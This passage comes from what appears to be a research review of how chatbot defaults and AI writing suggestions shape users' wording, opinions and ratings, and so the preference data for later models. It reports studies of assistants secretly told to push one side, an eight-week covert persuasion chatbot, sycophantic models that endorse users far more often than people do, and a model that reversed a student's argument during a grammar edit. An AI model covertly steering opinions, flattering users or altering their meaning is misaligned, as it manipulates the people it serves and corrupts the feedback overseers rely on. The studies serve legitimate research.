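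Users also did not become more alike in their wording. The average distance between different people's wording stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one person's successive messages was between 0.08 and 0.11. The distance between people should have shrunk if they were all learning a single best way to ask from ChatGPT. However, it could stay the same if everyone's wording changed in the same way, such as by gradually dropping greetings.

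Users' opening messages changed when they tried a new model. WildChat offered GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 on separate but identical-looking pages, and 246 users who had used GPT‑3.5 later tried GPT‑4. Their last few opening messages to GPT‑3.5 were nearly uniform in wording, and their first few to GPT‑4 were clearly different from those. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration. However, they measured the distance between old and new messages, which could also be large if users had moved from one habit to another. Two periods of anyone's writing also usually differ more than messages within one period. In addition, the users chose to try GPT‑4, perhaps because they had a different kind of work for it.

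### When the population changes but its members do not

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) drew on Microsoft's records to follow a more ordinary group of 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot, the company's chatbot, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had appeared in the records in the previous three months, so that most of the rest would be new users. They also sampled roughly equal numbers of people who were active on one day, two days and so on up to fifty or more, so that occasional users would not dominate the sample. For each person with enough days of use, they compared the first quarter of those days with the last quarter.

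Individual users barely changed. Their sentences grew 6 to 10% longer, the share of their conversations with a completed task rose by 0 to 2%, and by the end their conversations covered 10 to 30% fewer kinds of purpose and subject. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the whole population changed about three times as much as individuals did. In a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day from that population, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write something rose from 6% to nearly 12%.

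New users account for most of the difference. People who joined later asked for different things from the start, and people who became heavy users already wrote longer sentences and asked for more help with professional tasks in their first conversations. A company that looked only at its totals could mistake a change in who uses its chatbot for the chatbot changing people's habits.

The study's measures are too coarse to show whether users' tastes changed. Sentence length and broad purpose would not show whether users had started asking for bullet points or would now rate a bulleted answer more highly. The completion measure is also weak, since two human judges agreed on it in only 62% of a test sample. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. If half the users became briefer and half became wordier by the same amount, the average would not change.

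Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same analysis on a larger version of WildChat, and their comparison with Copilot gives reasons for caution in relying on WildChat. Among occasional users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also contains many prompts that follow an identical template, probably from people running automated jobs through the free service. Because users are identified only by a coded version of their internet address, one person can be counted as several users, and several people can be counted as one.

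These problems make it uncertain how well Zhu and colleagues' numbers apply to most people. Still, both studies support the main conclusion that people keep the habits they form early. Because the studies used different platforms, measures and ways of identifying users, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Did model updates narrow what people talk about?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) conducted the most direct search for a feedback loop in real conversations and built a mathematical model of such a loop. They suspected that people absorb ideas from a chatbot, later versions learn those ideas back from people, and the range of ideas shrinks as a result. If so, the variety of concepts in users' messages should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

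To test this, they took 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users and removed 97,809 that mostly looked automated. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the trunk. To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. With T for the size of the whole tree and S for the size of that branch, the measure is

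```
diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log(T)
```

Diversity is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, in which case S equals T. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing both concepts in a pair always holds a thousand. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

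Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among messages to GPT‑4 but rose among messages to GPT‑3.5. The pattern was clearer around model updates. Qiu and colleagues looked for a kink, a sudden change in the slope of the trend on the day WildChat switched to a new version. Most other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, should change gradually and leave no kink. They found a downward kink at all three updates with enough data, but the last, at an update to GPT‑3.5, was fragile and statistically significant on only two of their six measures of diversity.

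A kink in the total could still come from a change in who was using the site, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and tested whether each person's diversity fell after updates, allowing for the passage of time, language and other differences. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure the p-value was 0.07, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if updates had no effect. The p-values for the other three measures were between 0.35 and 0.98. The six measures use overlapping data and tend to move together, so six negative estimates are weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were independent.

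Even a firm result would not show what caused the drops. The test relies on the dates of the updates, and a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data. For example, it might be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they are not certain why the drops occur. They also assume that people on WildChat use chatbots much as everyone else does, which Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison makes hard to accept.

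Qiu and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that people vary their wording more after changing models, because someone could easily try new phrasings while discussing fewer subjects. Zhu and colleagues measured how 246 people phrased requests after choosing a different model, while Qiu and colleagues measured which ideas appeared after an update that users may never have noticed.

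### Prompts from 2023 and 2025

People's requests to ChatGPT became more clipped between 2023 and 2025. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English messages from each of those years, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among messages that set a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Polite or sociable phrases such as "please" fell from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%. More people pasted in material without an instruction or wrote a fragment such as "to English".

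Part of the shift comes from longer conversations, in which a user can write "try again" and rely on earlier messages. But the share of opening messages that named the action also fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. If they are right, this is a sensible response to better models and need not mean that people's preferences have changed.

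The comparison cannot show that users learned anything, because the two samples contain different people. ChatGPT's audience grew greatly between 2023 and 2025, and Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that newcomers could account for much of the difference. People may also have changed which conversations they share. In a small preliminary sample linked to a Reddit forum where enthusiasts exchange prompting advice, Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend, towards longer and more explicit requests.

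### Five days of conversations about relationships

Unlike public samples, an experiment can follow known individuals. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first remembered nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third had a profile drawn from a questionnaire.

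People's attitudes changed with all three. Each further session raised average ratings of closeness to the chatbot by 0.15 points and of its usefulness by 0.14 points, and participants became somewhat more willing to act on its advice. They also disclosed more personal information in their messages from one day to the next. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek advice or friendship from chatbots. Their ratings of how appropriate the answers were stayed about the same, so they were not just rating everything higher.

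Akbulut and colleagues attribute these shared trends to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that spent the five days without a chatbot. The topic also changed daily, and people may disclose more whenever they repeatedly discuss or write about their relationships, whether with a human interviewer or in a diary. About 10% of those who began the study dropped out, and people who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave. The final measurements came right after the last session, too early to show whether the changes lasted.

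The random assignment does allow a comparison between versions. Personal disclosures increased faster among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations than among those whose chatbot did not. Products can turn memory on by default, so this is some evidence that a default can change what people write. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had not planned this test in advance, and the overall difference in disclosures between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

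### Persistence, drift and cause

The logs provide the strongest evidence for persistence. People soon settle on a few ways of asking and a range of uses, and these change little over months of further use. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot steadily reshapes its users' requests, at least over the periods these studies cover. The first few conversations could therefore matter more than the next hundred. A default might still influence each new group of users as they form habits, even if it has little effect on established users.

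Nobody can tell from the Copilot data whether this happened. Users who joined later asked for different things, perhaps because they were different kinds of people, had started with a newer version of the product, or had heard from friends what it was good for. Distinguishing these explanations would require randomly assigning new users different defaults.

The evidence for drift is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues' result is suggestive but inconsistent, the change in prompts between 2023 and 2025 may reflect new users and more capable models, and the DeepMind study was short. None of the log studies measures taste directly. WildChat contains no ratings, so it cannot show whether users who still open every request with "can you" have come to expect longer answers or would now rate short ones lower.

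However, the requests in a developer's training data can change even if no individual user asks for different things. When people who want help with writing replace people who want facts, the next model is trained on more writing tasks. If the product's existing strengths attracted the new users, the default has influenced the data by selecting who uses the product. This is a kind of feedback loop, but a developer who mistook it for a change in individual users' tastes would look for the wrong remedy.

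## Do suggested drafts change what people write and think?

Experiments test whether suggestions change what people write by randomly assigning some people to get suggestions and others to write alone. Chat logs lack this comparison, so they cannot show what people would have written without a chatbot. Most experiments measure text written while the suggestions are on the screen. Some also measure what people later write without help or say they believe, which is better evidence of lasting change.

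### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Much of this research builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). 1,506 Americans replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and the others had an assistant built on GPT‑3 that suggested a sentence or two whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some writers that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word with the Tab key or keep typing.

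Independent judges then rated the opinion in each sentence. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts about 0.5 standard deviations towards its side. Convenience explains part of this, since the shift was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the shift was still 0.34 standard deviations among those who took four to six minutes, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

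A survey after the task measured opinion directly. Of the people whose assistant had praised social media, 45% called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The posts shifted more than twice as far, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Treating the posts as a record of what the writers thought would therefore overestimate the change in opinion.

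The survey came minutes after the writing, so it cannot show whether the new opinions lasted until the next day. The assistant was also far more one-sided than most defaults, yet even among writers whose view it contradicted, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received GPT‑3.5 suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the effect.

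About 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions shifted too. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, the people who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's view than average, which makes their shift more striking.

Psychologists have several explanations for why writing changes opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have written, adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting the text, or have one side's arguments fresh in mind. Only the last easily explains a change of opinion in people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also influenced what they wrote in their own words. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

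The second experiment tested whether warning people about the assistant's bias reduces its influence. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had each of them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change. Some participants were warned about the bias before writing, and others were told about it straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift.

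Warnings also failed in a different setting. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with a chatbot that tended to take their side. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Telling users about a default's slant may therefore do little to stop it from influencing their later feedback.

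### Changes in style and meaning

An assistant that isn't told to argue for a position is closer to an ordinary default. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested one with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. A randomly chosen group received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT‑4o.

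The suggestions made Indian and American writers' texts more alike. Average similarity between the two groups' texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved towards theirs. A program that predicted a writer's nationality from the email alone was right 83% of the time for emails written without suggestions and 60% for those written with them. The email task involved no national dishes or festivals, so the suggestions changed more than subject matter.

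Some convergence was almost inevitable, because the same model supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The result is also less certain than its tiny p-values suggest, because the calculation treats 2,784 pairs of unaided essays as independent evidence, although only 53 people wrote them. Participants' choice of subject changed little. The assistant always suggested Christmas first as a favourite festival, and 5 of 36 Indian participants with suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of 24 without.

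Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas also made different writers' stories more alike, although readers found the individual stories more creative, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI suggestions made people's analytical writing overlap more with the AI's wording, structure and sentiment. The increase was largest when people saw a complete answer, which chatbots usually give by default, instead of an outline.

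In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to GPT‑4o mini and let them decide how much to use it. About half of the 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without access.

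That figure does not show that the chatbot made people neutral, because the researchers randomized access to it but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been the most likely to let the chatbot write for them. The participants' ratings of their essays are more relevant to preference data. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. A thumbs-up from such a user would record their satisfaction but not that the essay sounded less like them.

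Abdulhai and colleagues also tested how models revise existing writing, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts using an expert's comments, and three models, including GPT‑5 mini, revised the same drafts using the same comments. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and added 40 to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students' revisions usually changed such counts by less than 5%. Some edits altered the argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the sentence to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

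Edits can also push many writers' opinions in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. They discarded rewrites that reversed the author's position. In the remaining rewrites, one Google model made the posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. The other models, including GPT‑5.6 Luna, a recent ChatGPT default, showed broadly similar patterns.

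No human writers took part in that test, so it did not measure how many people would have accepted the edits. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) warns that rewritten messages can become hard to trace to their author and hard for AI-text detectors to recognise. A developer collecting human-written training data could then include such messages by mistake.

### Writing and speaking without help

All of these style experiments measured text written or edited with AI. A few others took the assistant away.

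*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) studied 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. Those who used it had better ideas while they had access, but returned to their starting level when they worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. Their ideas also became more alike, and remained so without ChatGPT. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) likewise reports that people who received strategies written by a language model had less varied ideas during and after its use. These findings come closest to showing a lasting change in written work, but 61 students are too few to estimate its size reliably.

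A chatbot's vocabulary can also carry over into speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 496 English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's in 63% of cases, where 50% would mean no influence. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

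Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot can change which words people choose on their own. But participants took the test only minutes after the game and were describing pictures for a future player, so they may have reused words that had already worked.

Yakura and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in 824,634 podcast episodes, with data up to April 2026. They used software to select unscripted conversations and tracked words that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had changed in a similar way before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. The rise was about 30% in education and business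 podcasts, but in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common.

The timing is good evidence that ChatGPT was involved. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real one, use of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most did not rise comparably. After the real date, 28 of the 36 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

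The link between the podcasts and the experiment is plausible but unproven. Nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT, so the podcasts cannot show how the words reached them. Some speakers may have picked up "delve" from articles or colleagues. ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words, and podcast hosts are not typical speakers.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business ones. By then many people had learned to recognise it as a chatbot word, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Either change could explain the fall. Other words ChatGPT favours, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

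### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most of the opinion experiments last minutes and have participants address a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people bring their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After participants had used it as they normally would for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

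For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Before the eight weeks, the researchers also ran a smaller test, paying people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They told the chatbot to be positive about social media, instead of balanced, for a random half of these people.

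| What the chatbot did | When the researchers measured opinion | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | At the end of the eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | Immediately afterwards | 0.36 |
| Praised social media when people discussed it | At first, then three weeks later | 0.168, then 0.101 |

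In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have moved support by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points. The interval includes zero, so the covert arguments may have had no effect.

The covert arguments had little effect partly because people rarely encountered them. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the product. When it came up, the relevant sentences totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

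Low exposure is not the whole explanation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those people, the average shift among them was

```
0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations
```

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Part of the remaining gap may come from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect at once, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the shift was 0.099. This suggests that the effect fades, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

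### What this implies for slow drift

Velez and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a chatbot can steadily change political opinions through remarks users barely notice. Changes in opinion did not build up across the weekly surveys. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

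However, people in the covert group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income over the eight weeks, so any persuasive effect had little chance to accumulate. A shift can last when people discuss a subject at length, as in the social media test, where about 60% of the shift remained after three weeks.

Small individual shifts could also grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by assuming that each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the AI-edited opinions they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the AI system moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8. A single edit changes 0.5 to 0.53. The average opinion settles at about 0.64 if people give their starting opinion a weight of only 10%, and at about 0.53 if they give it 50%. The larger figure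 requires people who are very easily influenced and an AI system that edits everything they read.

A default style is more likely to cause drift than a political argument is, because a chatbot's usual tone, length and layout are present in nearly every answer, not 3.4% of conversations, and rarely contradict anything the user believes. Unlike a style that users find pleasant, political slant also has a commercial downside. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

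Yakura and colleagues' experiment shows that people can adopt a chatbot's words without noticing, but people who use a word more often don't necessarily rate answers containing it more highly. The history of "delve" suggests that usage and ratings can even diverge, if speakers dropped the word because they had begun to associate it with chatbots.

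## Does seeing a model's output change how people rate?

Developers train models on people's ratings and choices, so a default affects later models most directly if it changes how people judge an answer. The same problem arises in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products and learn from ratings that people give after seeing the system's output. Researchers have run experiments on those ratings since at least 2003.

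### Predicted stars and the ratings people give

A film service may predict that a viewer will give a film four stars, show them that prediction, and ask for their rating after they watch it. The service then uses the rating to check the prediction and to train the next version of its model. This works only if seeing the prediction did not influence the rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review a series of their experiments showing that displayed predictions do influence ratings.

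In one kind of experiment, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched it, and then rated it from one to five stars. The researchers controlled the prediction. Sometimes they invented the number, and sometimes they took it from a working recommender and raised or lowered it. Each star of change in the prediction moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction:

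```
rating given ≈ rating after an unaltered prediction
               + 0.35 × (stars added to the prediction)
```

The effect also appeared for films, songs and jokes. The slope is close to the one in the wheel of fortune experiment, which was about 0.36 per point. The match may be a coincidence, since people were estimating a fact in the wheel experiment and giving an opinion here.

The effect also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and the system predicts 4. If the same slope applies to the system's own mistakes, showing the prediction raises the rating to 3.35. The recorded error falls from 1 star to 0.65, although the prediction hasn't changed.

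One explanation is that people are unsure what they think and settle on the first plausible rating near the number they saw. Such uncertainty makes sense for a film they watched a year ago, but the effect also appears when they have just finished watching. It also appears when people spend their own money, so careless rating can't be the only cause. In another set of experiments, participants could buy songs by naming a price between 0 and 99 cents. An extra star in the predicted rating raised the price they offered by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to the song first.

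The price experiments also show that people were doing more than copying a number from one scale to another, though the effect is stronger when the scales match. People's star ratings moved less when the researchers displayed the prediction as a graphic instead of a number. Some people may also have treated the prediction as useful information about their own taste, which would be reasonable if the system had been right before. Their ratings would be sincere, but a developer still couldn't use them to check the prediction.

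Adomavicius and colleagues found that telling people an item was among their top recommendations, without showing a predicted rating, did not noticeably change their own ratings. The usual effect appeared when the list included predicted stars.

This matters for chatbots because their answers usually arrive without a score. Labelling a model as the default resembles putting an item on a recommended list, so it might have little effect on how people rate the answers. A suggested score or verdict should have a larger effect. But the list experiments tested only whether recommending an item changes its rating, not whether seeing similar items for a month changes what people like, which is the concern with a chatbot's usual style.

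### Annotators who see the model's labels

The closest experiment with language models, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), showed people labels suggested by a model. The 410 hired annotators produced over 7,000 annotations, most of them on passages from recorded group discussions in New York about health and Covid vaccination. They chose which of 20 labels fitted each passage, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each passage, and a label counted as correct if at least three had applied it.

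One group worked without help. The other groups saw labels from GPT‑4 as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or as options already highlighted in the form, which is a default in the strict sense.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT‑4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4 labels that at least 3 of 5 annotators applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT‑4 labels that at least 4 of 5 applied | 24% | 56–65% |
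| GPT‑4 labels that all 5 applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT‑4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. All five annotators agreed with GPT‑4 most often when its labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them, and the overlap with GPT‑4 remained high.

The F1 score in the last row is a common measure of accuracy. It compares the model's labels with a set that researchers treat as correct, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For a single label, the basic version is

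```
F1 = 2 × shared / (passages the model labelled + passages people labelled)
```

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 passages and people working alone also apply it to 20, but only 8 passages are in both sets. The model's F1 score is 16/40, or 0.40. Now suppose people see the model's suggestions, keep their own 20 labels and accept 8 more from the model. They have labelled 28 passages, 16 of which match the model's, so the score is 32/48, or 0.67. The model's labels have not changed, but its score has risen because the human labels it is scored against now include more of its own suggestions.

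In the experiment, GPT‑4's F1 score rose most on a label for health education and support from community organisations, from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, and its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they evaluated it against labels its suggestions had influenced.

The suggestions also changed what the discussions appeared to be about. Annotators working alone found 4 passages in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT‑4's list found 19. A health department counting labels to learn why people got vaccinated would draw a different conclusion from each set.

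Some of the increase may be a real improvement. Annotators working alone often disagreed with one another, and someone checking a passage against 20 labels can easily miss one. A suggestion might remind them of a label they would have accepted anyway. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, and they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as the others. Experts would have to label the passages without seeing suggestions to separate reminders from undue influence. Even if every accepted suggestion were good, the new labels would no longer be an independent test of GPT‑4.

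People also did not appear to accept suggestions just to finish sooner. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each passage with GPT‑4's help and 54 seconds without it, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about the suggestions.

The result does not transfer directly to preference data, because these annotators identified themes and did not say which answer they liked. Raters comparing two chatbot answers must see both answers, but they don't have to see an AI judge's opinion of them. The nearest equivalent would be a rating page that highlights the answer an AI judge prefers. Such a page would be tempting because AI labels cost so little, but it would probably influence raters most on close calls, where developers have the most reason to want a person's own opinion.

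### Standards that change during grading

People can also change their standards by reading more answers, even without seeing a score or suggested verdict. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's output. Nine developers used it, most of them to check names that a model had extracted from tweets. They graded answers as good or bad and wrote criteria for a good answer.

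The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered many criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some developers added a criterion after meeting a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model usually did. Two developers began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common such answers were, they wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns.

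When developers add a criterion, it is mostly because they have learned something, and they would be right to prefer their later grades. It is harder to tell why they relax one. They may have realised that it was too strict for the task, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes and started judging the model against its own usual performance.

One developer twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This is the opposite of criteria drift, because it preserves the standard set by the first few answers. If many raters do the same, the order in which they see answers could have a lasting effect on a dataset.

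A study of nine developers can show that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for it more systematically with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant read three prompts that someone might give a chatbot, such as a question about breakfast cereals or a request for a hint with an algebra problem. They wrote criteria for a good answer before seeing one, then read answers from GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash and added to or revised their criteria.

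Neither group of experts, the dietitians or the teachers, wrote any criteria about visual formatting before reading the answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations. The dietitians also went from no criteria about making answers understandable to an average of 4.2. The clients and former students had asked for clear layouts from the start.

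Szymanski and colleagues found that participants' later criteria often matched features already in the answers, including headings, lists and an encouraging tone. This is the most suggestive evidence that a chatbot's default style can become part of what people ask for. However, participants also objected to some of what they read. After one answer recommended diets that a dietitian thought harmful, the dietitian added a rule against them. A teacher wanted hints to stop after the first step, although the chatbots had gone further.

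The study had no group that wrote a second set of criteria without reading any answers, so some experts might have thought of formatting anyway after covering nutrition or algebra. It also didn't compare formatted answers with plain ones. If half the dietitians had read the same advice in paragraphs and still asked for bullets, the bullets in the chatbots' answers could not have been the cause. Experts who ask for a list may not rate one more highly. The study also didn't check whether the experts still held the new criteria the next day.

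### A preference for familiar and agreeable answers

Raters may favour conventional text even if no model has influenced them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and attribute it to people's liking for the familiar, which is well established in psychology. They argue that it is a major reason trained models give less varied answers than the models they started from.

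Researchers can measure how typical an answer is by calculating its probability under a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Conventional wording gets a higher probability than unusual wording. But a more probable answer might also be more accurate, so a fair test must compare answers that are equally correct. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tended to favour the more probable answer even when correctness was equal.

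The bias fits into the Bradley–Terry model as an extra term:

```
log-odds of choosing A over B = (quality of A − quality of B)
                              + α × (log-probability of A − log-probability of B)
```

If α is 0, raters ignore typicality. Suppose α is 0.5, and A and B are equally good but the base model makes A four times as probable. The odds of choosing A are then 4 to the power of 0.5, or 2 to 1, so raters pick A, the more conventional answer, 67% of the time. Collecting more ratings would give a more precise estimate of this preference but would not remove it, because it is not random error.

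Answers matched on correctness still differ in other ways. Conventional sentences are often clearer and easier to read, so part of what looks like typicality bias may be a preference for better writing. Typicality bias also cannot explain every loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research in which some models lost the most variety earlier, while learning to imitate example answers.

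Typicality bias is not evidence that chatbots have changed anyone's taste. A base model's probabilities mostly reflect text in general, and people could have preferred ordinary wording long before chatbots existed. The mere-exposure effect could extend the bias to chatbot prose if it becomes a large part of what people read, but these estimates do not compare people with different amounts of exposure.

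People also tend to reward agreement. Cheng et al. (2026) found that when users ask for personal advice, AI models endorse their actions 49% more often than human respondents do. In experiments, people who discussed a real conflict with an overly agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model.

Such a person's thumbs-up is sincere, but they give it after the answer has changed how they see the conflict. Someone who had first heard the other side might rate the same answer lower. The finding could explain why feedback favours flattery, as it apparently did in the GPT‑4o update of April 2025. It does not show that agreeable chatbots make people want more agreement, since people presumably already enjoyed being told they were right.

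### Raters who disagree with themselves

Before attributing a changed rating to exposure, a developer needs to know how much ratings vary without it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request is. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

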